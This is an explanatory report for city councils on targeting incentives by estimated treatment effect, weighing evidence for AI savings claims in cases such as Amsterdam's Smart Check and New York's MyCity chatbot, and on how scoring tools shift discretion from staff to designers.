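Targeting the people who are least likely to act can work badly, even though they have the most room to improve, as the student-aid experiment shows. The behavioural-science organisation ideas42 and the City University of New York (CUNY) sent texts and emails to community college students who had not yet renewed their applications for federal aid. The trial covered 25,167 students at three colleges in 2017, half of whom got the reminders, and 40,638 students at five colleges in 2018. The reminders raised the share who applied by the June deadline by 6.4 percentage points in the first year, from 37%, and by 12.1 points in the second.

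Athey and colleagues then used the 2017 data to estimate what would have happened if CUNY had reminded only half of the students. Reminding a random half would have produced half of the gain from reminding everyone, while reminding the half least likely to apply would have produced less than a third. Reminding the half chosen by the causal forest would have produced about 68% of the gain, and the best method would have produced about 75%.

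The best method was simpler than the causal forest. It first predicted each student's chance of applying without a reminder, then assumed that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. With a factor of 1.5, for example, a reminder would raise a 50% chance to 60%, but a 5% chance only to about 7% and a 95% chance only to about 97%. The method therefore ranked students in the middle first and the least likely applicants last. Reminders are a weak push and seem to work best on people who are already fairly close to acting.

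The practical gain for CUNY is small. Reminders are cheap and the study found no sign that they put anyone off, so CUNY could send them to everyone. The result matters more for expensive incentives.

Printed reports on home energy use are somewhat more expensive. Eversource, New England's largest electric utility, sends customers reports that compare their electricity use with that of similar homes nearby and suggest ways to save. Knittel and Stolper (*Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment*, 2025) analysed 15 waves of randomised trials covering 902,581 households. The reports cut electricity use by an average of 9 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month, or 1%, but estimated savings ranged from about 1 to 33 kWh. At the bottom of that range, a report may well cost more than it saves.

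Knittel and Stolper trained a causal forest on some of the households and applied it to others, choosing a household only if the predicted benefit exceeded the cost of sending the report. They estimate that this would have produced three to five times the net benefit to society of Eversource's own mailing. The gains were in the same range when they trained the model on earlier waves and tested it on later ones, which is closer to what a city would have to do.

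Grants for home improvements involve much larger sums. Christensen, Francisco and colleagues (2024), in *Energy Efficiency Can Deliver for Climate Policy*, studied the largest energy efficiency programme in the United States, where funding is guided by engineering models that usually overestimate savings. They predicted savings from the results of earlier retrofits instead. An earlier version of the study, Christensen and colleagues (2021), describes combining machine learning with households' energy bills from before the work. Targeting the retrofits with the highest predicted returns raised the estimated net social benefit per dollar invested from $0.93 to $1.23. However, past results are weaker evidence than a lottery would provide, because energy use in those homes might have changed for other reasons.

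In *Choosing Who Chooses*, Ida, Ishihara and colleagues (2022) report the only one of the four experiments to test what happens when residents can decide for themselves whether to join. In the summer of 2020, working with Japan's environment ministry, they recruited 3,870 households around Osaka and Nagoya. The programme paid a rebate of ¥100 (about $1 at the time) for each kWh that a household saved between 1 pm and 5 pm during one week in August, compared with its average in July. A lottery put 1,486 households into the programme, kept 1,577 out and let 807 choose. Nobody could lose money by joining, but only 37% of those with a choice joined.

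The researchers used the results to compare four policies. Their measure of the gain counts the cost of generating electricity and of running the programme, but not the rebates themselves, which only move money from one party to another. These are the estimates in the December 2024 version:

| Policy | Gain per household per season |
| --- | --- |
| Put everyone in the programme | ¥121 |
| Let everyone choose | ¥181 |
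| Put some in and keep others out | ¥186 |
| Put some in, keep others out and let the rest choose | ¥477 |

The last policy would put 31% of households in the programme, keep 24% out and let 45% choose. People have information about themselves that a model lacks, such as whether they plan to be away that week. Among the 45% who would choose, those who wanted to join would bring an average gain of ¥2,203, while enrolling the others would cause an average loss of ¥742, so their choices sorted them well. The estimates suggest that letting the remaining 55% choose would have reduced the gain.

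### How far a city can rely on these gains

Researchers estimated all of these gains by applying a targeting rule to data from a programme that had already run. That is weaker evidence than running the targeted programme and measuring the result.

The estimates also depend on the method. If analysts try many rules and keep the one that did best in a trial, part of its success will have been luck. Researchers can reduce this error by choosing the rule with one set of data and testing it with another, but the estimate can change with how they do this. In September 2023, Ida and colleagues put the additional gain from including choice at 42%. By December 2024 they had changed their correction for luck, and the estimated gain had more than doubled, although the policy still divided households in the same proportions. Estimates for the energy reports rose sharply too. Knittel and Stolper (2020)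 estimated that targeting raised net benefits by 12% to 120%, while the 2025 version reported a threefold to fivefold increase. A city would be wise to trust the direction of these results more than their size.

Small cities also struggle to measure treatment effects for subgroups. Suppose a city tests the $100 rebate by offering it to 250 of the 500 households in group A. If it finds the 5-point effect in the table, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or could exceed 10 points. Athey and colleagues found it difficult to estimate differences between students even with tens of thousands of them. A town of 10,000 people would probably have to borrow results from elsewhere or run a joint trial with its neighbours.

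None of these four studies tested a city government's own programme, and cities' claims about targeting can be much harder to interpret. *BFAAC Recommendations on Budget Decision Making Tool and Leveraging Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a memo from the Budget and Fiscal Affairs Advisory Committee to the council of Alexandria, Virginia, credits Wilmington, Delaware, with recovering $1.1 million in unpaid water bills through AI-optimised social media prompts. Some of the customers would have paid late without any prompt, so the total does not measure the prompts' effect. Only a comparison with similar customers who saw no prompt could show how many would have paid anyway.

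### Different terms for neighbours

Targeting by treatment effect means that two households on the same street can get different offers. Cities' existing discounts for pensioners or people on low incomes also do this, but they rest on a reason the council has debated and a fact about the household that anyone can check. To be honest with a family in group A, the city would have to say that it expects most households like theirs to pay for the improvement themselves. That will annoy people who have saved up for it, and it seems to reward those who have put it off.

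The explanation may also be wrong for that particular family. In the example, 25 of the 500 households in group A would adopt only with the rebate, but they don't get it because of how the other 475 behave. An appeal can correct a mistake in the family's records, but the family can hardly prove what it would have done without an offer.

A city can make this fairer by writing only to group B about the rebate but paying any household that applies. It would then save less. If half of the 350 households in group A that would have adopted anyway heard about the rebate and claimed it, the city would pay them $17,500, almost as much as it spends on the whole of group B. The council would have to decide whether equal access is worth that much.

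How much a resident loses by being left out also depends on the incentive. Someone who doesn't get a reminder loses very little, especially if the deadline is public, but someone who never hears of a large insulation grant could lose thousands of dollars. The case for open access is therefore much stronger for the grant.

The trial needed for targeting also treats people unequally. Half of the students in the 2017 experiment, chosen at random, got no extra reminders. This seems easier to defend than targeting, because random selection favours nobody and the unequal treatment ends with the trial. A council should still approve the trial in advance and know what the people left out will miss.

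### When those most in need respond least

Athey and colleagues found that reminders had the least effect on the students least likely to apply for aid. Students who had dropped out responded less than those still enrolled. If this pattern holds for other programmes, a tool that ranks people by treatment effect will tend to pass over those struggling most.

The pattern did not hold in the Japanese experiment, where the policy more often excluded higher-income households. The New England results are harder to interpret. The heaviest users of electricity cut their consumption the most, so a tool would send them the most reports, and in many places they are likely to have larger homes. A council can't know in advance whether targeting a particular incentive will favour richer or poorer households, so it should ask for the results by income and neighbourhood before it approves the targeting.

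A weak response may also mean that the offer is too small. A family that can't afford a $1,000 water heater probably can't afford one at $900 either. The model will estimate a low treatment effect for the $100 rebate, but that is little evidence of how the family would respond to a $700 grant or to help with the application. It may therefore make sense to try a different offer when a family's score is low.

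For a rebate that the city pays only on adoption, the conflict between need and efficiency is often milder than it looks. Add a poorer group C to the example, also with 500 households, where 5% adopt without the offer and 8% with it. The treatment effect is 3 percentage points, lower than group A's, but the city pays just 40 rebates, or $4,000, for 15 extra adoptions, about $267 each. Group A costs more than five times as much per extra adoption because many of its households would have adopted anyway. A tool that ranked the groups by treatment effect alone would put A ahead of C and waste most of the money.

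A council can also guarantee a minimum share for poorer areas. Suppose it has $20,000 for rebates, which would produce 100 extra adoptions if it all went to group B. If the council reserves $4,000 for group C, it gets 15 extra adoptions there and 80 from the $16,000 left for group B, or 95 in total. Councillors can debate in public whether the guarantee is worth five fewer adoptions. The loss would be much larger if the poorer group hardly responded, or if the city paid for each offer it made, as it does with home visits.

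The rule can also give a higher value to an extra adoption in a poor area, which has a similar effect but is less visible to residents. Evidence is limited on how targeting performs when fairness counts alongside efficiency. An earlier abstract of *Choosing Who Chooses* reported that including choice also did better than conventional targeting on measures that balance fairness and efficiency, but the later abstracts omit that result.

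### Gaming a public rule and debating a secret one

If residents know how a tool selects people, some will change their behaviour to qualify. A household that learns that rebates go to people who look undecided has a reason to postpone a purchase it was about to make. Ida and colleagues worried that households would inflate the rebate itself. It depended on how far August consumption fell below July's, so a household could earn more by running its air conditioner harder in July. They therefore told nobody how they would calculate the baseline until August.

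The secrecy ended at the beginning of August, when the households in the programme learned the formula, several weeks before the rebate week. A city could similarly finalise the data, then publish the rule before making any offers. Residents could then no longer influence their own scores, but they and their councillors could still question the rule. This works well for a single round, but if the city repeats the programme every year, people will remember the formula and could use it to influence their scores.

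Better terms can also make gaming unprofitable. At about ¥25 per kWh, a Japanese household that used an extra kWh every afternoon in July would have paid about ¥775 for the electricity and received only ¥700 more in rebates for the week in August. If the rebate had lasted a month, it would have received ¥3,100 more. Gaming is also harder when a tool relies on a building's age or last year's electricity bill, which are hard to fake, than when it relies on survey answers. One of the five characteristics in the Japanese rule was how capable people said they felt of saving energy. The rule more often excluded those who felt less capable, so anyone who knew this could claim to feel more capable to improve their chances of being offered the rebate.

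Permanent secrecy is harder to justify. Opower, which developed Eversource's reports, treats its method for selecting the "similar" homes as a trade secret. Knittel and Stolper believe that the method uses at least location and home size, but they can't be sure. Such secrecy may be tolerable in a leaflet about saving energy, but councillors need to be able to question any method that a city uses to hand out public money.

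A city may not need a complicated rule. In the New England study, a model that used only past electricity consumption performed about as well as the causal forest. A city could publish such a rule in one sentence: the offer goes to homes that used more than a certain amount of electricity last year. Ida and colleagues chose decision trees partly because they are easy to interpret, but theirs had six levels of yes-or-no questions. That allows up to 64 endpoints, more than most councillors would want to debate.

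Rules that change over time are even harder to scrutinise. *Dynamic Targeting*, a follow-up study by Ida, Ishihara and colleagues, shows that a policy that adapts as households receive repeated rebates can outperform a fixed one, partly because people learn and form habits. But a council that approved the rule last summer may not have approved the version now in use. It could require a new vote whenever the rule changes by more than a set amount.

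Even where the details must stay private for a while, the council can set public limits on what the tool may do. The Alexandria committee recommends public limits for a related exercise, in which council members divide points among the city's goals before staff draft the budget. Tempe, Arizona, which runs the original version, keeps its minimum and maximum allocations private. The committee wants Alexandria to publish its own and to add a check for fairness to disadvantaged groups. For a rebate programme, the council could similarly publish a minimum share for poorer areas, a maximum difference between the offers two households can receive, and a list of data the tool may not use. Staff could also estimate how many extra adoptions the city would lose by using the one-sentence rule instead of the complicated one. If the loss is five in a hundred, many councils would probably prefer the rule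 they can explain.

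## What cities save and what the tools cost

The estimates for student reminders and energy reports came from studies that assigned participants by lottery. Claims about what AI saves a city's own budget rarely have such strong support. The best evidence would be a randomised trial of the tool itself. A live test in which staff and the tool assess the same cases, or an independent audit, is also good evidence. Comparing a street before and after the city installs new equipment is weaker. Councils' estimates of their own saved hours are weaker still, and the savings figures in vendors' sales material are the weakest, though some may be accurate.

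Even when a savings figure is accurate, the council may not spend less. If a clerk finishes a report an hour early, the council still pays for that hour.

### Sewer videos

DC Water, Washington's water utility, inspects sewers by sending cameras through them. Traditionally, an operator tagged defects on the video and a certified engineer scored them. Pipe Sleuth, an AI tool the utility built with the technology company Wipro, finds cracks, roots and grease in the footage and scores the pipe.

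One claim is that the tool cuts the work on an hour of video from 75 minutes to 10. The figure seems to come from Intel (2022), the chipmaker whose processors run the software. Intel took it from an episode of its own podcast that covered Wipro's products, and warns readers that it does not audit other companies' data. DC Water's head of technology, Thomas Kuczynski, gave a similar figure in Route Fifty's *DC Water taps AI for sewer line assessments* (2020), saying that an hour of manual work falls to 10 minutes. He knew the work firsthand, but by then DC Water was marketing the tool to other utilities and expected a share of the revenue.

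The 10 minutes also cover only the software's time, not the staff's. DC Water's technicians still checked the videos with the highest and lowest scores. If they fully rechecked one video in five, for example, they would average 15 minutes per hour of footage.

Kuczynski put the cost at $3 to $4 a foot, compared with $7 for the older method. Part of that difference may come from the robots that now carry the cameras. The utility had used the software on only about 20 of its 1,900 miles of sewer, so the figures come from an early trial.

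The lower price didn't necessarily mean a smaller bill either. DC Water had been inspecting about 19 miles a year, which costs roughly $700,000 at $7 a foot. It wanted to inspect at least 4% of the network, or 76 miles, which is four times as much. At $3.50 a foot, that would cost about $1.4 million, twice as much as before.

The sales figures for the same product don't agree. Intel claims savings of up to 50% on finding defects and a return of up to 350% over three years. Wipro's *Pipe Sleuth* page lists savings of up to 75% on scanning and the same 350% return, but over five years. ITpipes, which sells a similar tool, claims to halve review time, far less than the cut from 75 minutes to 10. A city can't hold a vendor to "up to 75%", because a saving of 5% would also fit the claim.

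### Traffic lights

The evidence for Pittsburgh's smart signals is better, and enough of it is public to check. Surtrac, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, uses cameras to detect approaching vehicles. Software at each junction calculates how to divide green time to minimise total delay, revises the plan as often as once a second, and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading their way. Surtrac relies more on calculating schedules than on learning from past data, so it is a borderline case of an AI tool.

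In *SURTRAC*, Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013) tested their own traffic-signal system at nine junctions. They drove 12 busy routes 13 times under the old signals in March 2012 and 13 times under Surtrac that June. Average travel time fell by about 26% and waiting time by 41%. At midday, 11 of the 12 routes improved, but in each of the other periods four routes got worse on at least one measure. They used a fuel model to estimate that emissions fell by 21%.

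This is a real measurement, but it is small, the developers carried it out themselves, and the two sets of drives took place three months apart. The US transport department repeats the result in its database entry *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements*, where a reader could easily mistake it for the department's own finding. Results were more mixed in a later test on a corridor of 23 junctions. Drivers there stopped significantly less often when Surtrac was on, but midday speeds fell significantly on one stretch.

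Pittsburgh paid for the signals, and drivers got most of the benefit. Bauder (2018), in *Pittsburgh expanding system of 'smart' traffic lights to ease congestion*, reported that the mayor had set aside $11.3 million and planned another $15.1 million for more than 150 new signals, or up to $176,000 each. Smith and colleagues projected fuel savings of 64,580 gallons a year across their nine junctions. At $3 a gallon, that is about $21,500 a year per junction, so fuel savings alone would take about eight years to repay a $176,000 signal. Drivers' saved time could justify the investment much sooner, but neither saving appears in the city's budget.

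A council should also compare smart signals with ordinary improvements. SPC (2021), the regional planning commission, estimated that a programme of pedestrian upgrades brought benefits worth 32 times its cost. The work included 168 countdown signals and a head start for pedestrians at eight junctions in downtown Pittsburgh. The estimate seems to be based on standard crash reductions rather than counts of actual crashes, so it is no more reliable than the Surtrac figures. Still, it suggests that simple equipment can be hard to beat on value for money.

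### Hours saved on paperwork

Most claims about savings on paperwork are estimates of time. Swansea's council, in Wales, estimates that Microsoft's Copilot assistant saved 5,400 staff hours in four weeks, according to ITPro's *How Welsh councils are improving services with Microsoft Copilot*. That equals the work of about 36 full-time employees. But about 3,500 people at the council use Copilot. If all of them contributed to the total, each saved around 23 minutes a week, which is too little time per person for managers to eliminate a post.

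Saved time reduces spending only if somebody changes the budget. A council can leave a vacancy unfilled, cut overtime or end an agency contract. All of these are easier when the saved time is concentrated in one team that does one repetitive job. If the budget stays the same, staff spend the time on other work, which may well improve services. Carmarthenshire, another Welsh council, credits Copilot with helping it answer complaints within ten days, which benefits residents but doesn't lower the council's costs.

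Politicians can easily blur the difference between estimated savings and savings recorded in a budget. Delaware's governor announced about $117 million in estimated lifetime savings from 164 state efficiency projects. Delaware LIVE's *AI gives citizens a new way to check what government tells them* pointed out that the full report called these planning estimates, and that the state had not recorded them as savings in its budgets. The projects ranged from cheaper property to faster permits, so they did not test AI. But AI savings claims need the same check, and a councillor can make it by asking which budget line fell.

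### The full cost

The licence is the easiest cost to see. The city must also connect the tool to its existing systems and prepare the data, which can be slow. DC Water and Wipro spent 18 months building Pipe Sleuth, whose dataset contains 26,600 labelled images. Once the tool is running, staff must review its output, auditors must test it, and officials must hear appeals and correct mistakes.

Suppose a tool saves a city 30 minutes on each of 10,000 files, but each file then needs 6 minutes of review. Staff time costs $50 an hour, and the licence and audit together cost $100,000 a year.

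| | Every saved hour is cashable | Half are cashable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff time saved | $250,000 | $125,000 |
| Review | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Licence and audit | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Result before errors | $100,000 gain | $25,000 loss |

The tool is the same in both columns. The city breaks even if 60% of the saved hours lead to actual cuts in spending, so the finance director should ask what will happen to those hours before she signs anything.

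The table assumes the city has to pay for the review, perhaps because it needs more experienced staff. If the same clerks do it in the time they have saved, half the review cost disappears in the second column as well, and the city breaks even. The table also leaves out the cost of installation. If the city spends $150,000 connecting the tool and cleaning up its records, spread over three years, the $100,000 annual gain falls to $50,000.

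Errors could wipe out the remaining savings. If the tool causes one extra harmful mistake in every 100 files, and each costs the city $1,000 in staff time, appeals and repayments, the city loses another $100,000 a year. Only extra mistakes count, since clerks made some before the tool arrived. Most cities don't know how many, so they have no baseline for judging the tool.

Review costs also depend on the tool's design. A tool that read contracts for Surrey County Council, in England, showed reviewers the clause behind each finding, so they could check it without searching the whole document. techUK's *From AI pilot to operational use*, the vendor's own account, advises councils to look at three things before they expand a tool's use: what it missed, what staff had to correct and how long they spent reviewing. A council that collected those numbers in a pilot could fill in most of the table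 itself.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Cities also hope to save money by making better choices about whom or what to inspect. New York's figures for FireCast include no comparison with the inspectors' own choices, but Amsterdam made such a comparison when it tested a tool for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw examined the tool, and their account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

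Caseworkers in Amsterdam send suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, which would eventually replace the caseworkers' first decision about whom to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

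The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits. The developers chose a type of model whose scoring people can follow. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The city consulted its data protection officer, an outside privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry on the tool, one employee would check each flagged application, a second would investigate it and a third would make the final decision. Staff also received training against automation bias.

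One group, the Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, refused its approval. It persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop the project altogether. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Elected councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

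The city defined the model as fair if honest applicants in every group were equally likely to be investigated. The first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones, and it also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city tested its caseworkers in the same way and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The developers then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases. This removed the gap between nationalities, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

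The live pilot ran from April to July 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications, each assessed by both the model and a caseworker. Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved attention. It was biased again, this time against Dutch nationals and women. The journalists found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city had not checked for.

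The 20% gain may have disappeared in the pilot because the model was trained only on data about people the city had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot included everyone who applied. A city that relied on the internal tests would have announced a saving that did not exist.

The project manager wanted another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a tool with such a bias. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024.

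Amsterdam estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the tool, plus €35,000 on the Deloitte contract. The total is uncertain because existing staff did most of the work. If the savings forecast had been right, the tool would have repaid that in under three months. The city saved nothing and went back to relying on caseworkers, whose bias it had just measured. One councillor wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to the people the city was trying to reach.

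The pilot was still worth running, because it revealed the failure before the model replaced any caseworker. The public register lists Smart Check as out of use, but its entry, last changed in September 2025, includes the outdated claim that the model judges applications better than staff do.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York released its chatbot to the public first and dealt with the errors later. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service and launched in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, a website meant to bring the city's services together. In its launch announcement, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, the NYC Mayor's Office promised that business owners could ask a question instead of searching page after page, and that the bot would draw on more than 2,000 official web pages to help them comply with the rules.

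In 2024 reporters asked New York City's AI chatbot ordinary questions and got answers that would have led businesses to break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes some of these answers. The bot said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could reject tenants with housing vouchers. It also said shops could refuse cash, which a city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

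Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* that the city kept the bot running. The city added a warning that users should not treat the answers as legal or professional advice (The City, 2024). That shifted the work of checking answers from the city to shopkeepers, who had come to the bot to avoid reading the rules. In March 2025 the city expanded the bot to cover general government services.

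The New York City comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, then tested the bot for the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025). When auditors asked how to dispose of business waste, the bot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It also failed on a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but answered one about a "5 year old kid." This sensitivity to wording could shut out people still learning English.

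The technology office claimed that more than 95% of answers were accurate, but it based this on the prompts it recorded rather than on all the questions users asked. Using all the questions, the auditors got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. They and the office also disagreed about user satisfaction. Of more than 2,200 questions that July and August, only 70 received a rating, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The auditors reported this as 71% dissatisfaction, while the office divided the negative ratings by all questions and got about 2%. Neither figure is reliable, because unhappy users may be more likely to leave a rating, and users who leave none aren't necessarily happy.

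Building the bot's foundations cost nearly $600,000, according to The Markup, which could not establish the cost of running it. If people had used the bot at the summer 2025 rate throughout its life, that cost alone would be roughly $19 a question. The comptroller's figure of more than $100 million is not the price of the chatbot, because it covers the whole MyCity programme, including a childcare portal that has received over 140,000 applications. None of these figures includes the losses of any business that followed the bot's bad advice.

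Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the bot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving while discussing a $12 billion budget gap, though he conceded that half a million dollars would not close the gap. By 4 February the city had taken the bot down. Accountability worked, since reporters exposed the errors, auditors challenged the accuracy claims and a newly elected mayor acted, but it took almost two years. The wider problem remains. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that the state comptroller found in August 2026 that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on governing its use of AI.

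### The price of errors and of checking for them

Australia's Robodebt scheme, a national programme that used a fixed rule rather than AI, shows how expensive errors can become. The government took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and honestly claimed benefits for the other six appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to owe money. The money the scheme collected looked like a saving until it collapsed. The method was unlawful, and the government had to give back about A$750 million. It also paid A$112 million in compensation under a settlement that a court approved in 2021, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

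Other governments have made similar mistakes. The Pulitzer Center's account of Smart Check says Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud and the Netherlands wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of cheating on childcare benefits.

Checking is expensive too, and a city under pressure may see it as the obvious thing to cut. Suppose that $20,000 of the $100,000 in the invented case goes to the audit and $80,000 to the licence. Review and audit then cost $70,000, nearly half of the total. Without these checks, the city's gain would rise on paper from $100,000 to $170,000. But at $1,000 per error, the checks pay for themselves if they prevent 70 harmful mistakes in 10,000 files. That calculation counts only the city's money, not the harm to a tenant who loses her flat because a payment stopped.

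Leaving aside how many mistakes reviewers catch, the two city cases suggest that accountability costs less than going without it. Amsterdam's outside consultants took about 7% of the known spending on Smart Check. New York could have found its chatbot's worst errors before launch by asking it the questions reporters later asked, which would have taken a few people a few days. AI may also speed up some scrutiny. Delaware LIVE used an AI tool to compare the governor's press release with the 79-page report behind it, and says that work that once took hours can now begin in minutes.

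For some uses, properly reviewing a tool's decisions will still cost more than the tool saves. In those cases, the council should reject the tool rather than drop the review.

### What small cities can afford

In the invented case, the licence and audit cost $100,000 a year whether the city has 10,000 files or 2,000. Each file saves $20 after the cost of review, so the city needs 5,000 files a year to break even. A town with 2,000 files would lose $60,000 a year even if it could turn every saved hour into budget savings.

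Small cities can still afford simple uses of AI. Centralia, a small city in Missouri, uses generative AI for paperwork and Facebook posts. KBIA's *'An extra layer of protection'* reports that its aldermen have passed an ordinance requiring staff to check the tool's output, and that staff can be fired for unauthorised use. For a Facebook post, a careful read by the person publishing it is probably enough, without an outside auditor. The possible savings are also limited. The city administrator told KBIA that Centralia's real shortage is in its police force, where AI can't replace anyone.

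Jacob Montgomery, a political scientist, told KBIA that a customised system that keeps data on local computers can be quite expensive and may need specialists whom a small government doesn't have. A town that can't afford such a system has to send its data to an outside company or do without.

Towns could save money by sharing a tool. If five towns with 2,000 files each split the cost of one licence and one audit, each would gain $20,000 instead of losing $60,000. In practice the gain would be smaller, because many vendors charge by user or population, and the towns would first have to standardise their forms and records. Towns can share knowledge more easily than software. ai@cam's *What does it take for local government to use AI well?* (2026), which followed a workshop with local government staff, notes that many AI projects face the same challenges, so one council could reuse a test that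 another has written. A regional body, such as the commission that runs signal upgrades around Pittsburgh, could buy the tool, test it and publish the results for all its members.

Under a joint contract, one faulty setting could affect residents in all five towns. Lael Keiser, who studies how the public responds to government AI, told KBIA that people's errors are usually isolated, while a model's can reach many people very quickly. Each town hall might refer affected residents to the regional office, so the contract should name an official in every town who has the power to correct a local decision. It should also let any town switch the tool off without waiting for the other four.

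## Who gains power when a tool sets the priorities

If five towns share a tool, the regional office that runs it makes choices that each town's staff used to make. When one city buys a tool for itself, some choices also shift to managers and others to developers. The mayor or council can dismiss the managers but not the developers.

### Six choices in one tool

Somebody has to make six choices about a tool that scores people or programmes: its aim (what it predicts or rewards), its data, its weights, its threshold (the score that triggers action), its default (what happens if nobody steps in) and its override (how a person can depart from the result).

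Allegheny County's tool for calls about child neglect shows how control over priorities can shift. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that call workers already had access to hundreds of data items but found it hard to use them systematically, so the county introduced a single risk score. According to *AI Mismatches* (2025), a supervisor who thinks a high-scoring call should not be investigated must go through a separate override process.

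| Choice | Before the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Call workers judged whether a child seemed to be in danger | Developers chose to predict whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years |
| Data | Each worker looked up what seemed relevant | Developers chose from the county's linked records |
| Weights | Each worker weighed the facts in her head | A model calculates them from past cases, by a method that developers chose |
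| Threshold | There was no score, so each worker drew her own line | County policy sets one line for everyone |
| Default | Staff had to decide on each investigation | High-scoring calls go to investigation |
| Override | Staff needed none, since they made the decision | A supervisor has to use the separate process |

The change of aim is the easiest to overlook. Child protection staff decide whether to seek a removal, so a model's predictions of removals reflect both the danger to children and how the service tends to act.

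The threshold matters because the score is often wrong. *Better Together?* (2025), a study of a later version in another county, cites an accuracy figure of 0.72 for Allegheny. Given one child who was later removed and one who was not, the model would score the removed child higher about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Setting the threshold is a political decision because lowering it sends investigators to more families who pose no danger, while raising it misses more children who need help.

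The choice of data is political too. The county's records come from 21 sources, including mental health services and jail bookings. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the tool's creators defend their choices by pointing to accuracy, while Gerchick and colleagues reply that the design reflects values that others might dispute. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research that goes further, describing the developers' decisions as policy choices made outside democratic oversight.

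Voters had little say over the old choices either. The county now has one threshold that its elected leaders can at least question, which they could hardly have done with every call worker's private judgement.

### From front-line staff to system designers

Bovens and Zouridis (2002) described this kind of shift long before today's AI tools. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, they studied how computers changed discretion, the freedom to choose within the rules, at two Dutch agencies.

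Officials who awarded student grants once had a lot of discretion. They gave some women less money on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car decided the student could pay for his own education. When computers arrived in the 1960s, they mainly stored records and printed decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, the computer made the decisions, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected.

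Speeding fines changed in a similar way. A police officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved a road sign was missing. From 1990, cameras and computers issued fixed fines, and the law no longer let prosecutors reduce a fine because a sign was missing.

Bovens and Zouridis conclude that discretion had moved to the system designers, lawyers and IT experts who turned the law into software. They had to define vague terms and decide which databases to connect. In one case they built their own interpretation of the rules on students' travel expenses into the system, and a court later rejected that interpretation. Politicians had approved the new laws and the spending on computers, but they never openly debated whether they wanted this shift in discretion.

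Students gained something from automation, since arriving by car could no longer influence the decision. Both agencies, however, applied fixed rules to very large numbers of similar cases, and Bovens and Zouridis left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. A city budget is even less like their examples, because no law sets out how a council should choose between a library and a road.

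Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens returned to the subject in *Automated Discretion* (2020) and found that the designers' discretion seemed to have grown. In 2014 computers made 77% of decisions on Dutch child benefits, and they decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Data analysts had gained influence too, by working out which cases count as risky.

However, Zouridis and colleagues also cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that front-line staff kept their discretion while the computer system hid it. For instance, a caseworker who knows how the software treats each category can enter a borderline case under the one that gives the result she wants. A council may then have to question both the designers of the software and the staff who have learned to work around it.

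### Danaher's argument about algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, asks what this does to legitimacy. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. He doesn't mean that machines seize power, and he sets aside worries about privacy. His concern is that people will no longer understand how the state reaches its decisions. The argument has three steps:

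1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far they can do either.
3. Such reliance is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to wherever there is space. Workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher thinks that knowing the purpose is not enough when a government uses coercive power. Citizens must be able to examine the factors behind a decision, though they don't need to read every line of code.

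He accepts that we could, in principle, respond by building tools that people can understand, but he sees three obstacles: companies and governments keep methods secret, machine-learning models are often hard to interpret, and each new program rests on layers of older ones. He also answers the objection that programmers hold the real power. Rule by a small group of experts would also be a problem, he argues, and even they may not understand the whole system.

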